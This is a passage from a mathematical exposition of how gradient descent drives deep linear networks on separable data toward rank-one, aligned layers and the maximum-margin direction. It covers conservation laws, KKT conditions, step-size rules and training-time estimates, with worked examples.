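$W_1$ starts as a multiple of the identity, with a stable rank of 2. By the time its squared norm reaches 1, its stable rank is at most 1.01, although the loss is still around 0.2 or higher. No practical run reaches the loss of $10^{-62}$ in the last row, so that row is of theoretical interest only. The bound on the angle is quite loose. For 2 × 2 matrices one can compute the largest possible misalignment directly, and in the last row it is about 0.03°.

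At a loss of $1.5\times10^{-6}$, this network has a stable rank of at most about 1.001, whereas the stable rank was still 1.10 when $W_1$ started as the identity. Every term of $D$ is quadratic in the starting weights, so dividing all of them by ten divides $D$ by a hundred.

### Growth of one channel

A layer approaches rank one because its strongest channel grows much larger than the others. The weaker channels do not have to shrink, as the example initialized at the identity shows.

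Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, observed the same pattern in the balance between layers. They trained linear networks with two and four layers of 12 × 12 weights, using the squared loss and one random example per step. In networks with small random starting weights, the imbalance fell relative to the size of the weights, but mostly because the weights grew. The imbalance itself changed little, and these networks never became as balanced as those that started exactly balanced. The networks had twelve outputs, so the experiment tests the conservation law but not the rank-one conclusion.

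The amount of growth the mechanism requires depends on the network's width as well as the scale of its initial weights. Consider a two-layer network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, where every weight is drawn at random with variance 1/1,000, a common choice. The squared Frobenius norm of $W_1$ is then about 1,000, but its largest squared singular value is only about 4, so its stable rank starts near 250. The constant $D$ is roughly 1,000. For two layers, the conservation law also prevents the leftover from falling noticeably below its starting value of about 1,000.

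The stable rank can then fall to 2 only if the largest squared singular value rises to about 1,000, and by that time the end-to-end vector also has a length of about 1,000. If the data points lie within distance 1 of the origin, as Ji and Telgarsky assume, the logistic loss at that length is at least about $10^{-430}$, which is smaller than any positive number that ordinary double-precision arithmetic can store. So for a wide network with initial weights of this size, the theorem's limit is correct, but no actual training run would get near it. Much smaller initial weights would change that, because the leftover would be smaller too.

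### What the bound needs from the data, the loss and the steps

The proof of Lemma 2.6 does not use separability. It works for any differentiable loss that depends on the weights only through the end-to-end vector, so the same bound holds for a regression network with one output. *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) proves a similar bound for the squared loss. It splits each layer into a rank-one part, which carries the signal towards the output, and a remainder. The squared spectral norm of the remainder is at most the largest $\|E_k\|_2$ times a constant that depends only on the depth.

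*Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) notes that the conservation law holds for gradient flow but not for gradient descent, whose finite steps weaken it slightly. If $G_k$ is the gradient for layer $k$, a step of size $\eta$ changes $E_k$ by $\eta^2(G_kG_k^\top-G_{k+1}^\top G_{k+1})$. Ji and Telgarsky choose steps of size at most 1 that each lower the loss by at least $\eta/2$ times the squared length of the full gradient. Since the loss can't fall below zero, the changes in $E_k$ over all steps add up to at most twice the starting loss.

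The first bound of the lemma then holds with $D+2\mathcal R(W(0))$ in place of $D$. For the logistic loss, the added term is at most 1.39, which would be much larger than the 0.08 in the worked example. But the term shrinks in proportion to the largest step, and it is at most 0.014 when no step exceeds 0.01.

Weight decay changes the law in a different way, by shrinking the imbalance that plain gradient flow preserves. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* shows that with a decay rate of $\lambda$, the imbalance fades as $e^{-2\lambda t}$.

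Without such a penalty, the bound by $D$ forces a layer to be nearly rank-one only if its norm becomes large compared with $\sqrt D$. In regression, the weights usually stop growing once the network fits the data, so how close the layers get to rank one depends on how small and balanced they were at the start. On separable data, with a loss that approaches zero but never reaches it, Ji and Telgarsky prove that the norms diverge, so $D/\|W_k\|_F^2$ goes to zero from any start their theorem allows. Their proof of divergence itself relies on alignment. Once the squared norm exceeds $D$, the stable rank is at most $1/(1-D/\|W_k\|_F^2)$, so the stable rank goes to 1 and each rescaled layer approaches the rank-one matrix $u_kv_k^\top$.

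## How does alignment lead to zero loss and the maximum margin?

The conservation law alone doesn't guarantee that the layers grow, since a network stuck at a saddle point also satisfies it. Ji and Telgarsky therefore prove together that the layers grow and align and that the loss converges.

### Why the loss cannot get stuck

Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the full gradient. Since it can't fall below zero, the total is limited:

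$$\int_0^\infty\|\nabla\mathcal R\|^2\,dt\le\mathcal R(W(0)).$$

The gradient therefore cannot stay above a fixed positive size forever. The proof only needs the gradient for the first layer, whose size is a product of two factors:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial\mathcal R}{\partial W_1}\right\|_F=\|W_L\cdots W_2\|\,\|g\|,$$

where $g$ is again the gradient with respect to the end-to-end vector $w$.

Lemma 2.3 shows that training spends only a finite amount of time in any bounded region. If every layer has Frobenius norm at most $r$, all the scores are bounded, so the slope of the loss is at most some negative number $-M$ at every example. Moving $w$ along the maximum-margin direction $\bar u$ raises every signed score at a rate of at least the maximum margin $\gamma$, so $\|g\|\ge M\gamma$.

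The other factor, $\|W_L\cdots W_2\|$, could be tiny only if $w$ were tiny too, and the loss would then be close to $\ell(0)$, the loss of an all-zero network. Training starts with a loss of at most $\ell(0)$ and a non-zero gradient, so by time 1 the loss is below $\ell(0)$ by a fixed amount, and it never rises again. From time 1 on, the first-layer gradient therefore has norm at least $\varepsilon(r)>0$ while the weights are in the region, so they can spend at most a further $\mathcal R(W(0))/\varepsilon(r)^2$ units of time there. The largest layer norm therefore has no upper bound. Because the differences between the squared norms are constant, no layer's norm has an upper bound.

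Large layers can still have a small product. Take a three-layer network with

$$W_3=\begin{pmatrix}r&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&r\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both norms grow with $r$, but $W_3W_2=0$, so the first layer receives no gradient. The conservation law rules this out because gradient flow keeps $W_2W_2^\top-W_3^\top W_3$ constant, and here that difference would have to grow like $r^2$. In general, the alignment bound of Lemma 2.6 implies that once all the norms exceed some constant, $\|W_L\cdots W_2\|$ is at least half the product of the norms of those layers. A two-layer network doesn't need this step because the product is just $W_2$.

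Suppose that the loss stayed above some $\varepsilon>0$ forever. At every moment, at least one example would have a loss of at least $\varepsilon$, so its score would be bounded and $\|g\|$ would stay above a positive constant. Outside a finite stretch of time, $\|W_L\cdots W_2\|$ would also stay above a positive constant. The integral of the squared gradient over time would then be infinite, which contradicts the earlier bound, so the loss must go to zero. No finite weights achieve zero loss, so the norms diverge, and Lemma 2.6 gives the rank-one and alignment limits of Theorem 2.2.

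This argument by contradiction gives no useful rate. The constant $\varepsilon(r)$ depends on how far the loss has fallen below $\ell(0)$ by time 1, and that drop may be very small if training starts near a saddle.

For gradient descent, the sum of the step sizes takes the place of time. Ji and Telgarsky first show that this sum is infinite. The weights travel an unbounded distance while the loss falls by a bounded amount, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this would be impossible if the sum were finite.

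### Why the direction is the maximum margin

The loss can go to zero along any separating direction, so the limiting direction needs a separate argument. Write $w_\perp$ for the part of $w$ perpendicular to $\bar u$, and $z_i=y_ix_i$ as before. Lemma 2.10 concerns the support vectors, whose indices form a set $S$. If they span the input space, then for almost all data sets

$$\alpha=\min_{\|\xi\|=1,\ \xi\perp\bar u}\ \max_{i\in S}\ \xi^\top z_i>0.$$

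In whichever direction $w$ deviates from $\bar u$, some support vector lies at least $\alpha$ away on the opposite side. For the four data points used earlier, $\alpha=1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$.

Lemma 2.11 shows that this support vector prevents a large lean from growing. For the exponential loss and $n$ examples, if $w^\top\bar u\ge0$ and

$$\|w_\perp\|>\frac{1+\ln n}{\alpha},$$

then $w_\perp^\top g\ge0$, so moving $w$ against its gradient does not lengthen $w_\perp$. The logistic loss has a similar threshold, $2n/(e\alpha)$.

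The proof compares how strongly the examples pull $w_\perp$ inwards and outwards. When $w_\perp$ points away from a support vector, that example's score falls and its pull grows exponentially. Up to a common factor, it pulls $w_\perp$ back with a force of at least $\alpha\|w_\perp\|e^{\alpha\|w_\perp\|}/n$. Examples on the other side pull outwards, but their scores rise as $w_\perp$ grows, which weakens their pull. Since $xe^{-x}$ never exceeds $1/e$, their combined outward pull is at most $1/e$ times the same factor. The inward pull is therefore stronger whenever $\|w_\perp\|$ is large enough.

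For the four points, the formula gives a threshold of about 3.4, but because the points are symmetric, the pull is inward for a lean of any size. On less symmetric data, $w$ can stay permanently offset from the line along $\bar u$. A bounded offset doesn't affect the limiting direction, because $w$ grows without bound.

To apply this to a deep network, Ji and Telgarsky project the rows of $W_1$ onto the space perpendicular to $\bar u$ and call the result $\Pi_\perp W_1$. Under gradient flow,

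$$\frac{d}{dt}\|\Pi_\perp W_1\|_F^2=-2\,w_\perp^\top g.$$

Suppose that late in training the norm of $\Pi_\perp W_1$ is still more than 1% of the norm of $W_1$. Since the layers are nearly aligned and nearly rank-one, a comparable fraction of $w$ must then be perpendicular to $\bar u$. Because $w$ is very long by then, $\|w_\perp\|$ exceeds the threshold, and $\Pi_\perp W_1$ stops growing. The norm of $W_1$ still goes to infinity, so the fraction eventually falls below 1% and stays there. The same argument works for any percentage, so the top input direction of $W_1$ converges to $\pm\bar u$.

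In the earlier example that starts from the identity matrix, the fraction is still 19% at time $4.6\times10^{13}$.

### The limit as a minimum-norm solution

According to the corollary quoted earlier, the rescaled network's margin converges to the largest margin possible for a network whose layers all have norm one. This margin is $\gamma$, because the end-to-end vector of such a network has length at most one. The network can reach $\gamma$ only if this vector has length exactly one and points in the direction $\bar u$, which requires every layer to have rank one and be aligned with its neighbours. Any other channel takes up part of a layer's norm without lengthening the end-to-end vector.

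In the example, a third of the squared norm of $W_1$ at time 2.3 is in a channel that $W_2$ discards, so the rescaled network has a margin of 1.15 instead of the maximum of 1.41. By time 19,000, that share has fallen to one eleventh and the margin has risen to 1.35.

The calculation by Gunasekar and colleagues leads to the same structure by limiting the total squared norm of all the weights. That problem is defined without reference to individual layers, so it also makes sense for nonlinear networks.

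### A margin problem over all the weights

A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by $c>0$ multiplies its output by a fixed power $c^L$. A linear network with $L$ layers is homogeneous. So is a network with ReLU units, which replace negative values by zero, provided that it has no bias terms (trainable constants added within a layer) or connections that skip layers. Write $\theta$ for the vector of all the weights and $\Phi(\theta;x)$ for the output. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied the problem

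$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,\Phi(\theta;x_i)\ge1\ \text{ for all }i.$$

Solving it is equivalent to maximizing the normalized margin, $\min_i y_i\Phi(\theta;x_i)/\|\theta\|^L$. The data need not be linearly separable, but the summed loss must at some point fall below $\ell(0)$, which means that the network classifies every example correctly. Ji and Telgarsky proved that linear networks reach such a loss in training, but for nonlinear networks this is assumed.

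The central quantity in the proof is a smoothed margin. For the exponential loss it is

$$\tilde\gamma=\frac{\ln\bigl(1/(n\mathcal R)\bigr)}{\|\theta\|^L},$$

which differs from the normalized margin by at most $\ln n/\|\theta\|^L$. Let $\rho=\|\theta\|$ and $\hat\theta=\theta/\rho$. Lyu and Li show that under gradient flow

$$\frac{d\ln\tilde\gamma}{d\ln\rho}\ge L\left\|\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\ln\rho}\right\|^2.$$

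The smoothed margin therefore never falls, and it rises whenever the weights change direction. Since the smoothed margin is bounded above while $\rho$ goes to infinity, there must be arbitrarily late times when the direction hardly changes as the weights grow. At those times the weights point in almost exactly the opposite direction to the gradient of the loss.

From this, Lyu and Li deduce that every limit point of $\hat\theta$ is, after rescaling, a KKT point of the margin problem. KKT stands for Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, and a KKT point meets the first-order conditions for an optimum. Here these conditions require every constraint to hold and

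$$\theta=\sum_i\lambda_i\,y_i\,\nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta;x_i),\qquad\lambda_i\ge0,$$

where $\lambda_i$ can be positive only for examples whose signed score is exactly 1. These examples play the part of the support vectors.

The theorem also shows that the loss falls like $1/(t(\log t)^{2-2/L})$ and the length of $\theta$ grows like $(\log t)^{1/L}$. For a deep linear network, combining the second rate with the bound on the weaker channels gives a bound on stable rank: each layer's stable rank exceeds 1 by at most a constant times $(\log t)^{-2/L}$. Halving this excess bound requires squaring the training time with two layers and raising it to the fourth power with four, so the guarantee weakens with depth.

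Progress was similarly slow when Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With a fixed step size, the normalized margin was about $1.8\times10^{-4}$ after 10,000 passes through the data. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about $1.2\times10^{-3}$, but by then the loss was below $10^{-800}$.

### What the 2020 paper adds

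Lyu and Li's theorem allows for several limit points, so the direction of the weights could keep changing forever. They constructed a smooth homogeneous function for which gradient flow circles endlessly. In 2020 Ji and Telgarsky proved that this can't happen for networks built from standard homogeneous layers, because these networks belong to a class of functions that excludes endless oscillation. The path of $\hat\theta$ has finite length, so $\hat\theta$ converges. If the network's gradients also vary smoothly enough, the weights and the negative gradient converge to the same direction.

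For deep linear networks, this gives another proof of the rank-one limit. Each layer ends up parallel to its own gradient, which always has rank one, so the rescaled layer must approach rank one too.

The resulting Proposition 4.4 also covers all separable data sets instead of almost all. It drops the condition on the support vectors, which only the earlier proof needed. One example has two points with label $+1$, at $(1,0)$ and $(2,1)$. The maximum-margin direction is $(1,0)$, and only the point $(1,0)$ is a support vector. Its second coordinate is zero, so $\alpha=0$ and Lemma 2.11 does not apply. But in a single layer, the other point's contribution to the gradient shrinks so quickly that the second coordinate of $w$ stays bounded while the first goes to infinity.

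Proposition 4.4 has a stricter starting condition than the 2018 theorem. With four examples and the logistic loss, it requires an average loss below 0.17, whereas the 2018 theorem allows up to 0.69. However, Theorem 2.2, which doesn't use the support vectors, guarantees that gradient flow eventually meets the stricter condition. Gradient flow with the exponential or logistic loss therefore converges to the maximum margin for all linearly separable data, from any start that the 2018 theorem allows.

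### When a KKT point falls short of the optimum

A KKT point is the constrained counterpart of a point with zero gradient, so it need not be a minimum. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) examines when the limit of gradient flow solves the margin problem. In fully connected linear networks of any depth, the limit is always a global optimum of that problem.

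A short calculation explains why. With $h=\sum_i\lambda_iy_ix_i$, the KKT condition for layer $k$ is

$$W_k=(W_L\cdots W_{k+1})^\top h^\top(W_{k-1}\cdots W_1)^\top.$$

Multiplying out gives $W_{k+1}^\top W_{k+1}=W_kW_k^\top$, so the layers are exactly balanced. In a network with one output, balanced layers must have rank one, equal norms and perfect alignment. The end-to-end vector is a positive multiple of $h$, so it meets the first-order conditions of the ordinary maximum-margin problem. That problem is convex, so any point that meets these conditions is a global optimum.

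Lyu and Li's theorem also covers gradient descent with a small constant step size when the network is smooth, as a linear network is. By the same calculation, once the summed loss is low enough, such training must also approach the maximum margin and rank-one layers. This requires no condition on the support vectors, and the steps need not shrink as they do in the 2018 proof.

Removing connections from a linear network is enough to break the guarantee. Vardi and colleagues consider a network that computes $a_1b_1x_1+a_2b_2x_2$, trained on the single example $x=(1,2)$ with label $+1$. If it starts with $a=b=(1,0)$, the gradient for the second coordinate's weights is always zero. Training converges in direction to $a=b=(1,0)$, which gives a score of 1 with a total squared norm of 2. The weights $a=b=(\sqrt{1-\epsilon},\sqrt{\epsilon/2})$ give the same score with a total of $2-\epsilon$, so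 the limit is not even a local optimum. Using only the second coordinate would reduce the total to 1.

The same thing can happen in a fully connected ReLU network. Take two hidden units and the points $(1,\tfrac14)$ and $(-1,\tfrac14)$, both with label $+1$. Suppose that initially one unit is active on both points and has a positive output weight, while the other is inactive on both. The inactive unit never changes, so the active unit must classify both points. The limit has a total squared norm of 8, whereas using a separate unit for each point would need only about 3.9. Common random initializations produce this situation with positive probability, and moving the points closer to opposite directions can make the gap arbitrarily large. In this example, the lower-norm solution has a first layer of rank two, while the limit of training has a first layer of rank one, so a larger margin need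 not go with a lower rank in ReLU networks.

The argument about wasted norm also depends on which norm is used. If one measured each layer by its spectral norm, for example, extra channels no stronger than the top one would not increase the layer's norm. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) states the margin problem for a general norm instead of the Euclidean one, to study other optimizers.

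### Networks that are not homogeneous

Many practical networks have biases, skip connections or smooth activation functions, and are not homogeneous. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, extended the theory to networks that become approximately homogeneous as their weights grow. They define the homogenization of a network $f$ as

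$$f_{\mathrm H}(\theta;x)=\lim_{r\to\infty}\frac{f(r\theta;x)}{r^M},$$

where $M$ is the network's leading degree. Training must first reach a loss that is small compared with the error of this approximation, which is stricter than classifying every example correctly. From then on, under gradient flow, a modified margin increases, the weights diverge and their direction converges. If the network is also smooth in its weights, the limit is a KKT point of the margin problem for $f_{\mathrm H}$. For sufficiently smooth networks the results extend to gradient descent with any fixed step size, although a larger step requires a smaller loss at the outset.

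In a linear network with a skip connection, $f=W_2(W_1+I)x$, the identity matrix contributes only a lower-degree term, so $f_{\mathrm H}=W_2W_1x$ is an ordinary two-layer linear network. Once training meets the loss condition, the rescaled $W_1$ must therefore approach rank one, as it would without the skip connection.

The theory of Cai and colleagues covers residual networks without batch normalization, but it excludes normalization layers and softmax because their outputs are bounded. It therefore does not cover softmax attention or standard transformers, which contain both normalization layers and softmax attention.

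## Which conditions does the theorem need?

The theorem on zero loss and rank-one layers requires a network with one output and unconstrained weight matrices, linearly separable data, a strictly decreasing loss function, and a suitable initialization. The theorem on the maximum-margin direction also requires the loss function to have an exponential tail and the support vectors to satisfy a further condition. For most of these conditions, the conclusion can fail if the condition does not hold.

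### The data and the loss

On separable data the gradient never vanishes at a finite $w$, so the weights keep growing. If the data are not separable, the gradients from different examples can cancel at a finite $w$, and the weights can then stop growing.

Suppose the two-layer network from earlier, with $W_1$ starting as the identity and $W_2$ as zero, is trained on the same four points, but one in ten copies of each point has the wrong label. The average logistic loss then has a finite minimum, where each correctly labelled copy has a score of $\ln 9\approx2.2$. At that minimum, the end-to-end vector has length 1.55 and the singular values of $W_1$ are 1.46 and 1. The stable rank of $W_1$ falls from 2 to 1.47 and stays there, whereas on the clean data it goes to 1.

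For the same reason, the loss has to keep falling as the score $s$ grows. The squared hinge loss, $\max(0,1-s)^2$, reaches zero as soon as $s$ reaches 1. When the same network is trained with this loss on the clean data, it stops changing at a stable rank of 1.73. It fits the data perfectly, but its strong channel is only slightly larger than its weak one.

Ji and Telgarsky also require the loss to grow without limit as the score goes to minus infinity. The average loss never exceeds $\ell(0)$ during training, so no single example can have a loss above $n\,\ell(0)$, and this gives its score a lower bound. A bounded loss such as $1/(1+e^s)$ gives no such bound. The score of a badly misclassified example could then fall to where the slope is nearly zero, and the proof could no longer rely on that example's contribution to the gradient.

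The condition that the support vectors span the input space matters only for the direction of $w$. Ji and Telgarsky point out that the support vectors need only span the same space as the whole data set, because the gradient stays in that space. Their 2020 proof doesn't need the condition at all. Whether the condition holds still affects how soon the maximum-margin direction appears, especially when the steps are large.

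### The shape of the network

The bound on the weaker channels relies on the last layer being a single row. A last layer with several rows can have several growing channels, and the bound then fails.

The theorem also requires weight matrices that can take any values. The conservation law depends on the freedom to rescale and mix hidden units, and constraining the matrices' entries removes most of that freedom. Convolutional layers have such constraints, and diagonal matrices are the simplest case in which the theorem fails.

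Let $W_1$ be diagonal with entries $a_1,a_2$, and let $W_2=(b_1,b_2)$, so that $w=(a_1b_1,a_2b_2)$. If all four numbers start at 0.1 and we train on the four points, $a_1$ and $a_2$ stay equal because the data are symmetric about the diagonal. The loss goes to zero and the norms go to infinity, but $W_1$ is always a multiple of the identity, so its stable rank stays at 2. Without the diagonal constraint, the first gradient for $W_1$ from the same starting weights would have four equal entries and would push $W_1$ towards rank one, but the constraint discards the two off-diagonal entries.

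### The starting weights

Training must start where the gradient is not zero and the loss is at most $\ell(0)$, the loss of an all-zero network. A network with two or more layers fails the gradient requirement if all its weights start at zero, and training would then never change them. The gradient requirement only matters when the starting loss is exactly $\ell(0)$, because a lower loss means that $w$ is not zero, and on separable data the first layer then has a non-zero gradient. Setting $W_1$ to zero and giving the other layers a non-zero product meets both requirements.

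Ji and Telgarsky show with a small example why the loss matters. A two-layer network has a one-dimensional input, and the only example is $x=1$ with label $+1$. The first layer is a column $w_1$ and the second a row, written as a vector $w_2$, so the exponential loss is

$$\mathcal R=e^{-\langle w_1,w_2\rangle}.$$

Let training start from $w_1(0)=-w_2(0)\neq0$. Gradient flow follows

$$\dot w_1=\mathcal R\,w_2,\qquad \dot w_2=\mathcal R\,w_1.$$

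Adding the two equations shows that $w_1+w_2$ changes at a rate proportional to itself. It starts at zero, so it stays at zero, and the score is always $-\|w_1\|^2$. Subtracting the equations shows that $w_1-w_2$ shrinks. Both layers therefore shrink to zero, and the loss $e^{\|w_1\|^2}$ falls towards 1, the loss of the all-zero network.

These layers have rank one and are balanced and aligned from the start, so $D=0$. Training can therefore fail from a bad initialization even when the layers have this structure. However, a small change to the initial weights can prevent the failure. With one hidden unit, $w_1=1$ and $w_2=-0.999$, the sum $w_1+w_2$ starts at 0.001 and grows exponentially while the difference $w_1-w_2$ shrinks. The score turns positive within 3.8 units of time, and the theorem applies from then on.

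With a convex loss such as the logistic, at most about half of random starts meet the condition on the loss. The average of $\mathcal R(w)$ and $\mathcal R(-w)$ is at least $\ell(0)$, so the two can't both be below $\ell(0)$. Flipping the signs of the last layer turns $w$ into $-w$, and the usual random initializations make both equally likely. For the other starts, the theorem applies once training brings the loss below $\ell(0)$, but it doesn't guarantee that this will happen.

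### Step sizes for gradient descent

Unlike gradient flow, gradient descent can overshoot and raise the loss. How large a step is safe depends on how quickly the gradient changes, and in a deep network this depends on the size of the weights. Suppose that the slope of the loss function is at most $G$ in absolute value and changes at a rate of at most $\beta$, and that the data lie within distance 1 of the origin. Ji and Telgarsky show that while every layer has a Frobenius norm of at most $R\ge1$, the gradient changes at a rate of at most

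$$\beta(R)=2L^2R^{2L-2}(\beta+G).$$

Ji and Telgarsky use the step size $\eta=1/\beta(R)$, capped at 1. For the logistic loss, $\beta=\tfrac14$ and $G=1$. With $L=4$ and $R=3$, this gives $\beta(R)=29{,}160$ and a step size of about $3.4\times10^{-5}$, so a million steps cover a training time of only about 34.

For any fixed $R$, the weights eventually leave the region where the bound holds. The rule therefore raises $R$ as needed to keep it at least 1 above the largest layer norm. A step of size $1/\beta(R)$ can't change any layer's norm by more than 1, so the weights stay within the region during each step. The prescribed steps shrink rapidly with depth.

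| Largest layer norm | $R$ | Step, 2 layers | Step, 4 layers | Step, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.011 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | 11 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

Each step lowers the loss by enough to keep the total error in the conservation law bounded. If the starting loss is 0.69 and no step size exceeds $3.4\times10^{-5}$, the total error is below $5\times10^{-5}$.

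Late in training, the rule keeps steps much smaller than necessary. It is based on the steepest slope the loss can have anywhere, but once the loss has fallen to some small $\varepsilon$, both the slope and its rate of change are also about $\varepsilon$. The gradient then changes at a rate of roughly $\varepsilon R^{2L-2}$, so the safe step grows as the loss falls. Lyu and Li's theorem therefore allows steps that grow like $1/\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors, as well as small constant steps.

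### How long the limit takes

Lyu and Li's growth rates make it possible to estimate the training time. Apart from logarithmic factors, the loss falls like $1/t$. It is also roughly $e^{-\gamma\|w\|}$, where $\gamma$ is the maximum margin, so the length of $w$ is about $(\ln t)/\gamma$. Late in training the layers have nearly equal norms whose product is $\|w\|$, so

$$\|W_k\|_F^2\approx\left(\frac{\ln t}{\gamma}\right)^{2/L}.$$

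With four layers and a margin of 1, a squared norm of 100 requires $\sqrt{\ln t}=100$, or a training time near $e^{10{,}000}$.

One can check this in a case that reduces to a single equation. Take balanced rank-one layers, the exponential loss and a single example at distance 1 from the origin, with $w$ already pointing at it. Every layer then has the same norm $\sigma$, which grows at the rate

$$\dot\sigma=\sigma^{L-1}e^{-\sigma^L}.$$

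For four layers, the time to reach a large $\sigma$ is about $e^{\sigma^4}/(4\sigma^6)$. At $\sigma=10$ this is $e^{9{,}985}$, so the logarithmic factors that the estimate ignores lower the exponent only from 10,000 to 9,985. In the table, the layers start with norm 1.

| Training time | Squared layer norm, 2 layers | Squared layer norm, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 12.3 | 3.8 |
| 10⁸ | 22.2 | 5.0 |
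| 1.4 × 10⁴¹ | 100 | 10 |
| $e^{9{,}985}$ | about 10,000 | 100 |

Double-precision numbers can't represent a positive value below about $e^{-745}$. Unless the program works with logarithms of the loss, the gradient in the four-layer example therefore rounds to zero once the squared layer norm reaches about 27, long before the last row.

The bound on the rank at a given norm depends on $D$, the constant that measures the size and imbalance of the starting weights. The stable rank is guaranteed to be at most 1.01 once the squared norm reaches $101D$. If $D=1$, a four-layer network with margin 1 takes a time of roughly $e^{10{,}200}$ to get there. Dividing all the starting weights by ten reduces $D$ to 0.01, so a squared norm of 1.01 is enough. In the single-example case, the network reaches that norm while its loss is still 0.36. With a perfectly balanced start, $D$ is zero and the layers have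 rank one throughout training.

The network takes longer to leave the plateau around the origin when its initial weights are small. In the same four-layer example, the plateau lasts about $1/(2\sigma^2)$ units of time from a starting norm of $\sigma$, which is 50 for $\sigma=0.1$ and 5,000 for $\sigma=0.01$. Both are far smaller than $e^{10{,}200}$. If a network's layers are nearly rank one after a practical amount of training, this is mainly because of its small or balanced start, since its weights have not had time to grow very far.

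Increasing the step size as the loss falls also changes the number of steps needed. In Lyu and Li's rates for gradient descent, the sum of the step sizes takes the place of time. If each step is a fixed fraction $c$ of the sum so far, the logarithm of the sum rises by about $c$ per step, for small $c$. A time of $e^{10{,}000}$ would then take about $10{,}000/c$ steps instead of a number too large to run.

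### Steps large enough to make the loss oscillate

Classical theory guarantees that the loss falls at every step if the step size is below 2 divided by the largest curvature of the loss. Practitioners often exceed this threshold, and the loss then goes up and down in the short run but falls in the long run. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. Most proofs for separable data concern a single linear layer.

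Wu, Bartlett, Telgarsky and Yu (2024) proved in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* that gradient descent on a single layer works with any constant step size $\eta$. The loss may oscillate at first, but for large $\eta$ the oscillations end within a number of steps proportional to $\eta$, and the loss then falls steadily at a rate of about $1/(\eta t)$. With a budget of $T$ steps, choosing $\eta$ proportional to $T$ can therefore give a loss of about $1/T^2$. They also constructed a data set on which gradient descent with a constant step size can't beat a rate of $1/T$ unless the loss oscillates.

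Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) sharpened these rates in *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression*, using steps of about $\eta$ divided by the current loss. After $1/\gamma^2$ steps, the average of the iterates has a loss of at most $e^{-\gamma^2\eta/4}$, and a large enough $\eta$ makes this bound as small as one likes. On some data sets with margin $\gamma$, no method that uses only full-data gradients can even separate the classes in substantially fewer steps. The paper also extends the analysis to certain two-layer networks.

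In *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, Gong and Li (2026) showed that gradient descent with a constant step size $\eta=1/\varepsilon$ reaches a small loss $\varepsilon$ within a number of steps that grows only like a power of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. The power depends on the margin and on the dimension of the space that the data span. If that dimension is at most two, the number of steps does not depend on $\varepsilon$. The four points used here are an especially easy case because they have a margin of 0.89 once rescaled to lie within distance 1 of the origin. When the margin is above $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$, the loss never oscillates, whatever the step size.

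These rates describe the loss, not the direction of $w$. For a fixed step size, Wu and colleagues conclude that $w$ converges to the maximum-margin direction. When the step size $\eta$ grows with the budget, they leave open whether it does, because the norm of $w$ may already be as large as $\eta$ when training stops.

*Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) found that large steps can leave a lasting component of $w$ outside the maximum-margin direction when the support vectors do not span the data space. In some data sets, the oscillations amplify that component before it settles. The direction of $w$ still converges to the maximum-margin direction in the limit, but it may be far from it at any finite time.

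This can happen even without oscillation, as with the two points $(1,0)$ and $(2,1)$ from the previous section, whose maximum-margin direction is $(1,0)$. Starting from zero with the logistic loss, gradient flow takes the second coordinate of $w$ to about 0.5 while the first keeps growing. A single gradient descent step of size 100 instead takes $w$ to $(75,25)$, which is 18° away from the maximum-margin direction. Both points then have such high scores that the gradient is close to zero, and raising the first coordinate from 75 to 76 would take more than $10^{31}$ further steps.

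For networks with several layers, theory about large steps mostly concerns regression. In *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) study diagonal networks of any depth, trained with the squared loss and with all layers starting out identical. For finite but limited step sizes, they prove that the weights converge and that the limit nearly minimizes a weighted sum of absolute values, which favours end-to-end vectors with few non-zero entries. Earlier work on such deep networks needed exponentially small steps for a comparable result. The step size acts like a change in the starting weights, and its effect vanishes as the steps shrink. Because the result concerns sparsity, it doesn't bear on whether the layers approach rank one.

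*Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* analyses a deep linear network with full weight matrices, trained to reproduce a fixed matrix under the squared loss. The layers start as small multiples of the identity, except the last, which may start at zero. When the step size is somewhat above the stability threshold, the imbalance between the layers' singular values shrinks to zero instead of staying constant.

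Two scalar weights with the loss $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-5)^2$ show the mechanism. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the imbalance $w_1^2-w_2^2$ by $1-\eta^2r^2$, where $r=w_1w_2-5$ is the current error. The curvature at a minimum is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, which is smallest, at 10, when the weights are equal in size. If $\eta$ is a little above 0.2, the curvature is too high for gradient descent to settle even at that minimum, so the error keeps oscillating and this keeps shrinking the imbalance.

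None of these papers proves the same result for a fully connected linear network of arbitrary depth on separable data, and the mechanism doesn't carry over directly. With two scalar weights and the logistic loss, the slope of the loss replaces $r$. After the oscillations end, this slope falls roughly like $1/(\eta t)$ or faster, so the factors that multiply the imbalance at each later step have a positive product. Large steps can therefore reduce the imbalance but generally don't remove it.

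## What changes with several outputs and squared loss?

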